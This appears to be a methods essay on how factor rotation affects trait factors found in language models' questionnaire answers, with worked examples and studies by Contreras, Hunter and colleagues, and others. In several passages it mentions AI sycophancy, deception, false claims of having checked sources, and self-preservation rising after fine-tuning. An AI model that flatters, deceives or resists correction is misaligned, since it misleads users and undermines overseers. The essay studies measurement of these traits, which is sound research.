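Hunter and colleagues looked for their trait clusters outside the behavioural scores, using an earlier version of the project with six factors. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 24 traits, one at a time, and measured how each training run shifted the model's internal activations on 50 neutral prompts. If the behavioural factors corresponded to internal directions, traits at opposite ends of a factor should have shifted the activations in opposite ways. They did not, even after the researchers removed the shift that all the training runs shared. Of the six factors, only Empathy appeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict. The traits and the model have since changed, so the result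 is weak evidence about the three current factors. However, high congruence between models would not have revealed this mismatch between the behavioural factors and the activations.

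## Why language-model data may fix the axes only weakly

When Contreras left out one developer at a time, the factor space itself sometimes changed. Several features of language-model data could cause such changes, or could make the axes depend on the rotation rule. Published studies document these features fairly well, but the features' effect on rotation is mostly inferred from algebra and from research on human questionnaires.

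### Many runs, few models

Giving a model the same questionnaire again makes the estimate of its average answers more precise but provides no information about how other models would answer. Contreras had 375 rows of data but only 25 models. In the invented six-item example, the sycophancy and deception items correlate at .41. The standard error of that correlation would be about .04 with 375 independent respondents and about .17 with 25.

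Similarities between models from the same developer reduce the information further. Four of the 17 developers supplied 12 of the 25 models. If models from the same developer always gave identical answers, the data would contain about as much information as 12 independent respondents (25² divided by 51, where 51 is the sum of the squares of each developer's number of models).

Developers differ in how close they come to this worst case. Anthropic's three models all score between 1.4 and 1.7 standard deviations above average on both Responsiveness and Deference. Google's three models range from −1.79 to .95 on Responsiveness. In Plisiecki and colleagues' data, Gemini-2.5-Flash scores 5.52 on the main component and Gemini-2.5-Pro scores −7.54.

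With so few models, one unusual model can strongly influence a factor. GPT-5.4 Nano scores 3.72 standard deviations below average on Verbosity, while OpenAI's other three models are close together, slightly above average. Contreras's published scores imply that GPT-5.4 Nano accounts for 58 per cent of the variance in Verbosity. It may be the main reason the Verbosity factor changed so much without OpenAI's models (φ = .611), but Contreras dropped all four together, so the refit doesn't isolate its effect. Anthropic's models account for 46 per cent of the variance in Guardedness, the factor that changed most when they were dropped.

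Extreme scores don't explain every change that results from leaving out a model. Kimi K2.5 is close to average on Boldness, yet leaving it out lowers the congruence for that factor to .867. By contrast, leaving out the only AI21 model or the only NVIDIA model changes almost nothing. This sensitivity to the sample was observed directly.

### From an error in the correlations to an error in the loadings

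Loadings are calculated from correlations, so errors in the correlations carry over. Hu, Hu and Wu (2018), in *Analytical Standard Errors for Exploratory Factor Solutions*, express this with the delta method, which approximates a complicated calculation by its slopes:

cov(Λ̂) ≈ J cov(Σ̂) Jᵀ

Here Σ̂ holds the estimated correlations and Λ̂ the estimated loadings. Each entry of J measures how much one loading changes when one correlation changes slightly. The loadings have no simple formula in terms of the correlations, so Hu and colleagues obtain these slopes by differentiating the equations that the extraction method solves. Rotation is a further step with its own slopes. The formula is an approximation for large samples, and this sample has only 25 models.

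The six-item example shows how much the rotation step can matter. The table gives the results when the sycophancy–deception correlation is one standard error lower or higher, using the standard error for 25 respondents. Both cases assume that the hidden-disagreement items stay halfway between the other two pairs and that all communalities stay at .64.

| Sycophancy–deception correlation | .24 | .41 | .58 |
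|---|---|---|---|
| Varimax loadings, sycophancy items | .79, .15 | .75, .27 | .67, .43 |
| Items that stay after varimax | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Oblimin loadings, sycophancy items | .82, −.04 | .81, −.02 | .80, .00 |
| Items that stay after oblimin | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Correlation between oblimin factors | .47 | .67 | .91 |

Under varimax, ordinary sampling error determines whether any items remain in the questionnaire. Under oblimin, the same four items remain, but the correlation between the "sycophancy" and "deception" factors can range from moderate to so high that separate names seem unwarranted.

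Errors of this kind also occur in much larger human datasets. *Item Reduction, Psychometric and Biometric Properties of the Italian Version*, a study of a questionnaire on body perception, reports an interval for every loading. Its eighth item loads .41 on the first factor, with an interval from .28 to .54, and its largest cross-loading is .23, with an interval from .12 to .34. Both estimates satisfy Contreras's cutoffs (.40 for the main loading and .30 for cross-loadings), but each interval extends past its cutoff.

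Five of the nine sycophancy items that Contreras retained have main loadings between .44 and .48. If we treat a loading as a correlation between an item and a known factor, a loading of .44 has a standard error of about .16 with 25 independent models. This standard error is four times the distance between the loading and the .40 cutoff, and it doesn't include the uncertainty about where the axis lies. Another sample of models could easily produce a different list of sycophancy items, even under oblimin.

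Two rotation rules can also give almost the same loadings but different standard errors. Zhang and Preacher (2015), in *Factor Rotation and Standard Errors in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, found this in a real data set with oblique versions of varimax and quartimax. They then compared four rules from the same family and found that the standard errors were similar when each item belonged to one factor, but differed when the loading pattern was complex. Two rules that agree in one sample therefore may not be equally stable in the next.

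Analysts can also estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing respondents at random with replacement, repeating the analysis, and recording how much each loading varies. Zhang, Preacher and Luo (2010), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for Ordinary Least Squares Factor Loadings and Correlations*, compared five ways of calculating confidence intervals for rotated loadings from such results. With language models, drawing individual runs would again measure only how consistently each model answers, so analysts have to draw models instead, or whole developers if models from the same developer resemble each other.

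Standard errors look too large when factors switch order or sign between draws, as Hu and colleagues note, so analysts often align the solutions first. But alignment can also remove real uncertainty. Principal components from different draws are often approximate rotations of one another, and *Fast, Exact Bootstrap Principal Component Analysis for p>1 million* (2014) argues that this rotation reflects genuine sampling variability, which intervals calculated after alignment leave out. The same reasoning applies to the congruences from Contreras's refits, because target rotation aligned the refits before they were compared.

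Sampling error also affects target rotation. Beauducel and Hilger (2023), in *Robust oblique Target-rotation for small samples*, simulated a modified version that averages cross-loadings over blocks of items to reduce the effect of errors in single loadings. The modified version estimated the correlations between factors with less bias than ordinary target rotation, especially with small samples and many factors.

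### A general component that rotation can divide

The main component that Plisiecki and colleagues found is unusually strong. It explains 47.1 per cent of the variance in the 45 questionnaire scores, while the second explains 12.0 per cent and the first five together explain 74.0 per cent. Of the 45 scores, 32 correlate with the main component at more than .50 in absolute value. The highest correlations are with questionnaires on different subjects, including empathy (.946), mindfulness (.938) and difficulties in regulating emotion (.930).

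Two analyses suggest what the component reflects. In one, Plisiecki and colleagues told the models to answer again as a typical human would. They selected the statements on which this instruction reduced disagreement between models, and built a score from the models' original answers to those statements. The score correlates at .864 with the component, as one would expect if models differ in how readily they claim to have human experiences.

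In the other, three psychology students rated statements on six properties. Statements about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component (a standardised coefficient of .233 after adjusting for the other properties), and socially desirable ones negatively (−.406). Together, the six properties explain only 22.1 per cent of the variation in 289 statements' correlations with the component, so "claiming inner experience" is only a partial description.

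Plisiecki and colleagues did not rotate the components of the 45 scores, so we can only infer how varimax would change them. An invented example with similar explained variance gives a rough idea. In this example, the questionnaires form five groups of nine, every questionnaire is equally related to its own group, and all the groups correlate equally with each other. With suitable strengths for these relations, the first component explains 47.1 per cent of the variance and the first five together explain 74.0 per cent.

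| | Unrotated | Varimax | Oblimin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the first factor | 47.1% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Variance explained by each other factor | 6.7% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Main loading of each questionnaire | .69, on the first factor | .77, on its group's factor | .86, on its group's factor |
| Loadings on the other groups' factors | – | .19 | 0 |
| Correlation between factors | 0 | 0 | .55 |

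(The oblimin percentages are squared loadings, which do not show how much the correlated factors overlap.)

Varimax turns one dominant general component and four small ones into five equal factors. Every questionnaire meets Contreras's cutoffs, so an analyst could give the factors five separate names, such as "empathy" and "emotion regulation". The general component appears only as cross-loadings of .19, which many tables leave blank. Each factor still correlates at .45 with the general component, so a model that readily claims inner experience would tend to score high on all five. Oblimin also produces five factors, but the general component is easier to notice because the factors all correlate with one another at .55.

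Real questionnaires are less regular than this, and other language-model data may contain no such component. The largest correlation among Contreras's five oblimin factors is .38, which is weak evidence for a general factor. The variance shares in that study, from 4.9 to 8.0 per cent, depend on the rotation, so they can't show whether there is one.

The 47.1 per cent figure itself also depends partly on rotation. Before combining the questionnaires, Plisiecki and colleagues reduced each one to a single score. For 19 of the 45, that score uses the first of two to four oblimin factors, which need not be the direction in which models differ most. In a questionnaire on the Protestant work ethic, for example, the first of four factors accounts for only 12 per cent of the variance of the statements. Another rotation could produce a different first factor and so change the scores used in the main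 analysis.

Some of these scores also rest on very few models. Only nine models answered every item of a 39-item anxiety inventory, and only two completed a coping questionnaire. Plisiecki and colleagues computed intervals around the models' scores on the main component by resampling questionnaires while keeping the same 50 models, so the intervals don't show how the component would change with other models.

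### Factors made of reversed statements

A habit of agreeing with statements can produce a factor that doesn't reflect any trait. Reversed statements are recoded so that a high score always indicates more of the trait, but a model that agrees with everything then gets high scores on ordinary statements and low scores on reversed ones.

Suppose ten ordinary statements and ten reversed ones all load .60 on one trait after the reversed ones are recoded. The ordinary statements also load .20 on the habit of agreeing, and the reversed ones load −.20 on it.

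| | Quartimax | Varimax | Oblimin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | .60, .20 | .57, .28 | .63, 0 |
| Reversed statements | .60, −.20 | .28, .57 | 0, .63 |
| Correlation between factors | 0 | 0 | .80 |

Quartimax keeps the trait on one factor, while varimax and oblimin put the ordinary statements on one factor and the reversed ones on another. An analyst who didn't check the wording might give those two factors different trait names. Quartimax splits the statements in the same way once the loading on the habit exceeds about .25.

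Peereboom and colleagues found a factor of this kind in 399 runs of GPT-3.5 and 387 of GPT-4 on the HEXACO-60, a human personality questionnaire with 60 statements and six intended traits. They extracted factors by principal axis factoring and used an oblique rotation, but did not say which. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reversed statements. They repeated the analysis at ten fixed temperatures, with 401 new runs for each, and again found no sensible structure.

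Their confirmatory models, which assigned each statement to its intended trait, also failed. For GPT-3.5, some estimated correlations between factors exceeded 1, which is impossible. For GPT-4, the estimation did not reach a solution. The same model produced a usable solution for the answers of 365 people, although it fitted them only moderately, with a comparative fit index of .75.

This shows that wording can dominate a factor. It doesn't show that another rotation would have recovered the traits, and I doubt one would have, given how badly the confirmatory models failed. The study is also old for this field. The preprint dates from 2024 and the journal version from 2025, and all the language models tested are from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 series.

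Newer models still show the habit. Contreras gave 25 models from early 2026 a standard Big Five questionnaire. On a five-point scale, their average extraversion score was 3.89 on the ordinary statements and 3.26 on the reversed ones after recoding. Cronbach's alpha, an index of how consistently statements measure the same thing, was .93 for the ordinary extraversion statements and fell to .17 when the reversed ones were included. Contreras also cites Wang and colleagues (2025), whose factor analysis of language models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire did not recover the five traits.

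For Contreras's own questionnaire, the gap between ordinary and reversed items is at most .22 within any factor. This small gap does not rule out a habit of agreeing. All the retained items of a factor count in the same direction on the original scale, so such a habit would shift the final scores of ordinary and reversed items equally and leave no gap.

Plisiecki and colleagues included an eight-item scale that comes close to isolating response habits, taken from *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020). Parallel analysis still suggested two factors for the language models' answers. If there is nothing for the items to measure, these factors probably reflect response habits.

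### Items that lie between two traits

A model that praises weak work is pleasing the user and also hiding its real judgement, so an item about such praise may load on both a "sycophancy" factor and a "deception" factor. If many items are like this, few will lie close to any axis.

Items that load on both factors can make varimax fix the axes less firmly. With two factors, the varimax score rises and falls regularly as the axes turn, peaking every 90 degrees. The larger the difference between its highest and lowest values, the more firmly the data fix the axes. Suppose two items load .80 on the first factor only and two load .80 on the second only. The score is .82 on the correct axes and zero on axes 45 degrees away. If we add four items that load .57 on both factors, the score on the correct axes is still .82, but the score at 45 degrees rises to .41. The best position is the same, but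 the difference is half as large, so a small disturbance of a given size would move the peak about twice as far.

In this example, the mixed items leave the axes correct but less certain. The earlier calculation with two mixed items showed that such items can also make quartimin place its axes wrongly. Together with Zhang and Preacher's result for complex patterns, this gives good reason to expect trouble from mixed items, but it is still an inference that they cause it in language-model questionnaires. Many of the items that Contreras discarded may load on several factors, but they may instead load weakly on all of them, which would not harm the axes.

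Varimax and oblimin can lead to the same factor names even with 25 models if the items form well-separated groups. Suppose three sycophancy items load .80 on one factor, three deception items load .80 on another, and the true correlation between the factors is zero. Sampling error might raise all the correlations between the two groups of items from zero to .20, about one standard error. Varimax then gives each item loadings of .79 and .13, while oblimin gives loadings of .80 and zero, with a correlation of .31 between the factors. With either rotation, a researcher would keep all six items and would probably choose the same two names. Even if the correlations between the groups rose to .41, the varimax cross-loadings would be only .27, which is below the cutoff.

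The judged behaviour that Hunter and colleagues analysed may be closer to this case, because varimax produced similar factors in three data sets without any alignment. Contreras's sycophancy items, which ended up on four factors, are clearly further from it.

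## Which checks and evidence can favour one rotation

Contreras's sycophancy items ended up on four factors, so readers have to decide whether to trust the axes that separated them. The figures that papers usually report don't help readers decide. Fit indices are identical for every rotation of the same factors. Changing the extraction method alters only the loadings that go into the rotation, usually very little, so the same rotation rule places the axes in almost the same position.

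Cronbach's alpha rises with the average correlation between a scale's items and with the number of items. In the six-item example, the two items of each pair correlate at .64, so each pair has an alpha of .78. The "reticence" scale from the unrotated axes and the "sycophancy" and "deception" scales from varimax therefore look equally reliable. A "dishonesty towards users" scale made of all six items has an alpha of .88, even though its items correlate less on average (.55). An analyst who chose the rotation with the highest alpha would mostly be choosing the longest scales.

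A scale can also have a high alpha even when its results depend on the format of the questions. Contreras reports alphas of at least .93 for all five scales. The models were also given 60 short scenarios, five for each of the 12 kinds of behaviour, and chose one of four options for each. Their rankings on the scenarios were unrelated to their rankings on the ordinary statements about the same behaviour, with an average correlation of −.07.

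### Replication under a single rule

Split-half congruence is more informative than alpha, but it only compares the factors from a rotation rule in one half of the sample with the factors from the same rule in the other half. Suppose both halves give exactly the correlations of the six-item example. Varimax then produces the same "sycophancy" and "deception" factors in each half, and quartimax produces the same general factor in each half. φ is 1 for both rotations, even though they lead to different names for the factors.

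Aligning the solutions by target rotation before comparing them makes the test even weaker. If the analyst rotates the quartimax solution towards the varimax one, the two become identical, and φ rises to 1 for both factors. This happens with any two orthogonal rotations of the same factors, so a high φ after target rotation is evidence only that the solutions share a factor space.

Hunter and colleagues count two factors as the same if their congruence (φ) is at least .85. They cite Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge (2006), who set a stricter threshold based on how similar practitioners of factor analysis judged pairs of factors to be. Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge concluded that a φ from .85 to .94 indicates fair similarity, and that only factors with a φ above .95 can count as equal. Contreras applies the .95 threshold. On the same scale, the lowest congruence between Hunter and colleagues' models,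 .92, indicates fair similarity.

*A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* describes the proposed cut-offs for Tucker's φ, from .80 to .95, as mostly rules of thumb. Significance tests are a poor replacement because a φ below .80 can be statistically significant even when the two factors differ.

### A procedure for comparing rotations

Comparing the spaces spanned by the loadings is a useful first step, because rotation cannot make a space stable if it changes from sample to sample. For two loading tables on the same items, the analyst replaces each table's columns with perpendicular columns of length 1 that span the same space, giving Q₁ and Q₂. The singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the canonical correlations between the two spaces. The first is the largest cosine between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. Each later one is the largest cosine between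 directions perpendicular to those already chosen.

Two rotations of the same factors always have canonical correlations of 1, so these correlations are useful only for comparing samples or extraction methods. If the smallest correlation is low, like the .46 that Contreras found when excluding OpenAI's models, no rotation rule can stabilise a factor that depends heavily on the corresponding direction.

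If the space is stable, the analyst rotates the same extracted loadings with several rules, such as varimax, quartimax, oblimin, and geomin with two values of ε. Each rule needs many random starts. Weide and Beauducel considered the number of starts in their simulation sufficient when adding more changed the varimax value by no more than .0001 and the average congruence with the true loadings by no more than .001. The true loadings are unknown with real data, but an analyst can compare each new best solution with the previous one.

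The next step is to match the factors, allowing for differences in order and sign but without rotating the axes. Quantargo, a site with documentation for R software, describes a function that does this. It looks for the alignment with the highest overall congruence and leaves the loadings unchanged. It returns a single number for the whole solution, which can hide a change in one factor. Analysts should therefore also report φ for each factor, the items that move, and the correlations between the factors.

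The table does this for the six-item example, with varimax as the reference and the same cutoffs as before.

| Compared with varimax | φ, "sycophancy" | φ, "deception" | Varimax items that stay | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartimax | .94 | .35 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Oblimin | .94 | .94 | 4 of 4 | .67 |
| Geomin, ε = .0001 | .95 | .95 | 4 of 4 | .64 |

The first column is misleading on its own. The varimax "sycophancy" factor is as congruent with the general quartimax factor, which the analyst would call "reticence", as it is with oblimin's "sycophancy" factor. The large values are positive in all three columns of loadings, and this alone makes φ high. Even the varimax "sycophancy" and "deception" factors have a φ of .76 with each other. The list of items shows a difference between the factors that is not visible in φ.

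Items can also move to a different factor in real data when every φ is high. Hunter and colleagues report that 16 of the 19 traits have the same main factor in all three of their models. The main factor for self-preservation, one of the traits most relevant to safety, differs between models, and its average loading is only −.07 on the factor it is listed under in their table.

The last step is to have people name the factors without knowing which rotation produced them. Each person should see the retained items and the signs of their loadings from only one rotation, so that a name from one solution doesn't suggest a name for another. They should be able to answer "no common theme". Including a few lists of randomly chosen items would show how readily people find a theme where there is none. If people call the same factor "sycophancy" under four rotation rules, the name doesn't depend on which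 of the four was used. If people who see the same list disagree on its name, the problem lies in the items or the naming, and changing the rotation may not solve it.

### Simple structure as evidence

Thurstone believed that the loadings themselves could give the analyst a reason to prefer one rotation over another. He argued that a very simple pattern of loadings would be an unlikely coincidence if the axes were arbitrary.

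With m factors, an analyst can always rotate an axis until m − 1 items have zero loadings on it, so m − 1 zeros are no evidence for that rotation. Thurstone therefore required at least m zeros in every column of the loading matrix. This is one of three rules from his 1935 book, which Suzuki transcribes in a mailing-list post, *因子分析の単純構造(長文)*. Thurstone wrote that such rules can "overdetermine" the axes, meaning that each axis has more zero loadings than are needed to fix its position.

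A small calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose ten items have arrows of length .80 that point in random directions in a plane. An item's smaller loading is below .10 if its arrow lies within 7 degrees of an axis. Directions that differ by a quarter turn are equivalent here, so all ten arrows have to fall into the same 14 degrees out of 90. The chance that some pair of perpendicular axes has all ten items that close is 10 × (14/90)⁹, or about one in two million. An analyst who found such a pattern would have good reason to think these axes were special.

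According to *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, Thurstone described the five rules in his 1947 book as "probably" sufficient to make such a solution unique, but he did not claim to have proved it and called for more work on the question. He relied in the end on plots of the loadings on each pair of factors, and wrote that he never interpreted a result without looking at them first. In a convincing plot, most items lie near the origin or along two streaks that radiate from it.

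### When varimax can recover the true factors

The statisticians Karl Rohe and Muzhe Zeng turned Thurstone's idea into a theorem in the same article. It concerns kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, divided by the squared variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and distributions with heavier tails usually have more. Rohe and Zeng assume that

- the respondents are independent draws from the same population,
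- the factors are independent of each other and have variance 1, and
- every factor has a kurtosis above 3.

If these assumptions hold and the sample is large enough, applying varimax to the respondents' scores recovers the true factors, apart from their order and signs.

A formula in Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, shows why. Suppose all the factors have mean zero and the same kurtosis κ. An axis is a weighted sum of the factors with weights a₁, a₂ and so on, whose squares add up to 1. The average fourth power of the scores along this axis is

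3 + (κ − 3) Σⱼ aⱼ⁴.

The sum Σⱼ aⱼ⁴ is 1 if the axis coincides with a factor and .5 if it lies halfway between two. For heavy-tailed factors with a kurtosis of 6, the kurtosis is therefore 6 along a true axis and 4.5 halfway between two. Varimax favours high fourth powers, so it selects the true axes. For normal factors, the kurtosis is 3 in every direction, and the data cannot fix the axes.

The formula also implies that varimax can produce the worst possible axes. Suppose half the models score 1 and half score −1 on each of two factors. The kurtosis of each factor is then 1, and the formula gives 1 on the true axes and 2 halfway between them, so varimax applied to these scores would put both axes 45 degrees away from the factors.

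Language-model data probably do not meet the assumptions, because models from the same developer are not independent draws and the number of models is small. Han and Zhang show that, for a fixed kurtosis, the sample size varimax needs grows roughly with the square of the number of factors, and that a kurtosis close to 3 can raise it further. Contreras has five factors and 25 models, so its sample size equals the square of its number of factors. The theorem leaves out constants, so 25 is not an exact minimum. It also assumes that the scores contain no error apart from the unknown rotation, so it is optimistic for a questionnaire.

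With so few models, one outlier can also create a heavy tail. GPT-5.4 Nano accounts for 58 per cent of the variance in Verbosity, which by itself puts the kurtosis of those 25 scores above 8. Varimax would tend to place an axis through that model, and the axis could move if that model were removed. Rohe and Zeng guarded against this in their analysis of the words in 300,000 *New York Times* articles. They discarded 12 of the first 50 components because a few articles dominated them. In the eight components they finally kept, the articles form clear streaks, and varimax aligns the streaks with the axes.

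Ordinary factor analysis applies varimax to the items' loadings instead of the respondents' scores. Rohe and Zeng's method can rotate the loadings and scores separately and link them with a "middle matrix", which *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* notes implicitly allows the factors to correlate. For the loadings, the items have to meet the same assumptions as the respondents. One assumption is a kurtosis above 3, and the zero loadings in Thurstone's simple structure help to meet it, because any variable that is zero in more than five sixths of cases, but not in all, has a kurtosis above 3.

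The other assumptions are harder to defend for a questionnaire. Researchers don't draw items at random from a population of possible statements, and the loadings on different factors may not be independent. In a perfect simple structure they are dependent, because an item that loads on one factor must have zero loadings on all the others. Varimax still finds that structure when the factors are uncorrelated, but this follows from the varimax formula and does not show that the factors caused the answers.

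### Circles and clusters

When the items' arrows are equally long and spread evenly around a circle, an arrangement called a circumplex, the data don't favour any pair of axes, because every pair has about the same number of items between them. Thurstone discussed a plot of this kind and conceded that it "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". Software still returns a solution for such data.

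Selecting items can hide a circumplex. Suppose a large pool of items has arrows of length .80 spread evenly around a circle. On any pair of axes at right angles, 49 per cent of the items satisfy Contreras's cutoffs, because their arrows lie within 22 degrees of an axis. If the analyst turns the axes by 45 degrees, an entirely different 49 per cent satisfy the cutoffs. Either set would make a questionnaire with a clean loading table. A simple table is therefore evidence for its axes only if it includes the items that the analyst later discarded.

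Clusters of similar items create the opposite problem, because they produce simple structure by design. Thurstone's argument depends on each item being a separate coincidence. If five of the ten items in the earlier calculation paraphrase one statement and the other five paraphrase another, the items lie in only two directions and provide no more evidence about the axes than two items would. The chance that some pair of axes at right angles lies within 7 degrees of both directions is then 31 per cent, instead of one in two million. With an oblique rotation it is certain, because an axis can pass through each cluster.

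Pettersson and Turkheimer (2010), in *Item selection, evaluation, and simple structure in personality data*, tested how much simple structure depends on how items are selected. They compared two sets of human self-reports with simulated data that had either strong or weak simple structure. Self-reports on relatively unselected words for describing people showed little sign of simple structure, while those from a carefully constructed questionnaire showed a moderate degree. In both sets, much of the simple structure came from a strong dimension of positive against negative evaluation. This is a plausible concern for language models too, because socially desirable statements stood out on the main component that Plisiecki and colleagues found.

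Contreras's five factors cut across the 12 groups in which the items were written, so the wording alone is less likely to have produced them. This does not favour the oblimin axes over other rotations. To judge the axes, we would need the loadings of all 240 items, to see whether they form streaks along the axes or fill the space between them.

### Testing fixed zeros on new models

A confirmatory model can turn the pattern from one rotation into a prediction. For a questionnaire of 100 items that each belong to one of five correlated factors, the model sets 400 loadings to zero. Twenty of these zeros only fix the axes, and the other 380 can be tested against new data.

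In the six-item example, an analyst might read the varimax solution as two unrelated traits and treat the loadings of .27 as zero. A confirmatory model of this claim predicts that the sycophancy items don't correlate with the deception items. If they correlate near .41 again in a new sample of AI models, the claim fails. The oblimin pattern sets the same four loadings to zero but lets the factors correlate, so it can reproduce the .41. Two of its four zeros fix the axes, while the data could have contradicted the other two but did not.

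The new data have to come from new models, not from new runs of the same models, as in Contreras's confirmation half. The analyst should also test the competing patterns on the same items. If two rotations lead to different sets of ten items, a comparison of their fit is partly a comparison of the items.

A successful test favours the axes only because so many of the zero loadings are correct. Questionnaires made of paraphrases can pass it easily because their wording produces the zero loadings.

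### Predicting behaviour

Predicting observed behaviour well is not enough by itself to favour one rotation. If an analyst uses all the factor scores together to predict a behaviour, every rotation predicts it equally well, because the regression weights change to offset the change in the scores, just as the loadings do in the equal-fit proof.

Predicting a behaviour may take fewer factors under one rotation than under another. Suppose the rate at which models give up correct answers under pressure correlates at .60 with varimax "sycophancy" and at zero with varimax "deception", but at .42 with the first unrotated factor and −.42 with the second. Both pairs of factors explain 36 per cent of the variance in that rate. The varimax account is simpler because it uses only one factor, and it would be more convincing if "deception" alone predicted a different behaviour, such as false claims to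 have checked a source. Zinbarg and Revelle used this kind of evidence to compare Eysenck's axes with Gray's.

With 25 models, the comparison has little power. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of .60 runs from about .27 to .80, so it includes .42. Imperfect measures of behaviour reduce the power further. Contreras estimates that the reliability of the human ratings is between .31 and .62, so even if self-reports matched behaviour perfectly, the highest correlation one could observe would be between .55 and .78.

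The choice of behaviours can also bias the comparison towards one rotation from the start. Contreras wrote four prompts for each of the five oblimin factors, and the raters judged one statement per factor. A study comparing rotations would have to choose the behaviours before anyone saw the factors. It would also have to correlate every behaviour with every factor, because a behaviour can support an axis only if the other factors in that solution do not predict it.

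Measures that need no raters avoid some of these difficulties, because a researcher can count words or disclaimers without a factor name in mind. In Contreras's data, however, such measures of behaviour offer little evidence about where to put the axes, because they are only weakly related to questionnaire scores. Self-reported Verbosity correlates at .12 with the number of words per response, .26 with the number of disclaimers, and .35 with unprompted offers of further help (interval from .01 to .64). Self-reported Responsiveness correlates at .09 with the amount of formatting.

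### Changing one trait on purpose

Researchers can run a test on language models that is hard to run on people. They can train a model to be more sycophantic and see which other answers change. The predicted changes depend on the rotation, because if one factor rises by a unit and the others stay constant, each item changes by its loading on that factor. The table gives the predicted changes for the six-item example, in standard deviations.

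| Items | Quartimax general factor | Varimax "sycophancy" | Oblimin "sycophancy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | .73 | .75 | .81 |
| Hidden disagreement | .80 | .57 | .44 |
| Deception | .73 | .27 | −.02 |

The deception items distinguish the rotations far better than the sycophancy items, which should rise by about the same amount under each. If the deception scores do not change, the training moved the model along the oblimin axis. If they rise as much as the sycophancy scores, it moved the model along the general factor.

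Actual training rarely moves a model along one axis. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, untargeted traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the targeted trait. Some of these changes were in traits on a different varimax factor from the target. Training a model to cooperate, a trait on the third factor, raised its punitiveness, a trait on the second, by .62 on their standardised scale. Training a model to claim sentience raised its self-preservation by 1.10. Self-preservation has an average loading close to zero on all three factors, so most of that change lies outside the space they span, and no rotation could represent that part.

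The direction of the change also depends on the training method. Fine-tuning on demonstrations produced side effects that correlated at .71 with those of the same method on other models, but only .42 with those of reinforcement learning. Two researchers who trained for sycophancy with different methods could therefore find support for different axes. Much of the effect also isn't specific to the trait. The side effects of training for a given trait correlated at .58 with the average side effects of training for other traits. A researcher therefore needs control runs, such as Hunter and colleagues' fine-tuning on data that targets no particular trait, and should subtract the changes those runs produce.

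Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their training examples never showed just one trait. An answer written to be sycophantic may also contain a false statement, so the model could learn to deceive directly from that example. If sycophancy and deception rise together, the two may be linked within the model or in the training data. If scores on the deception items stay unchanged, the result is easier to interpret, provided the sycophancy scores rose and the deception scores had room to rise.

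Even a clear result from a training experiment would not fully settle the choice of rotation, because a questionnaire's factors usually describe how models differ from one another, whereas training changes a single model. If developers tend to discourage sycophancy and deception together, the two will correlate across models even if training can change one without the other. Experiments can show which traits a researcher can change separately, but those traits may not be the axes that describe the differences between models most simply.

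### When to leave the factors unnamed

If several rotations span the same stable space but lead to different factor names, the analyst can describe the space itself, using results that rotation does not change. For example, a paper could state that five dimensions account for 31 per cent of the variance in models' answers, and publish the full loading table without calling any dimension "deference".

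Single items are more useful when the question concerns a specific behaviour. *Exploring the persome*, by Revelle, Dworak and Condon, emphasises how well individual items can predict outcomes such as people's smoking, exercise and self-rated health. A scale score can hide this relation if only one of the scale's items predicts the outcome. An item's wording also stays the same under every rotation, so a reader can see what the model agreed with.

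Single items, however, contain more error than scales, and there are many of them. If an analyst correlated 240 items with one behaviour, about 12 would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. The analyst therefore has to choose a few items beforehand or replicate the result on other models.

Factor-score indeterminacy is another reason for caution, and Peeters concludes that the factor model might not suit traditional behavioural surveys. Repeated answers to a single item avoid this indeterminacy, but they still measure only the AI model's self-reports.

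Contreras's nine sycophancy items are a good case for reporting items individually, because nobody has published how they would load under other rotations. If a report gives how often a model says it would weigh an objection instead of backing down, readers can compare that rate directly with what the model does when a user objects.
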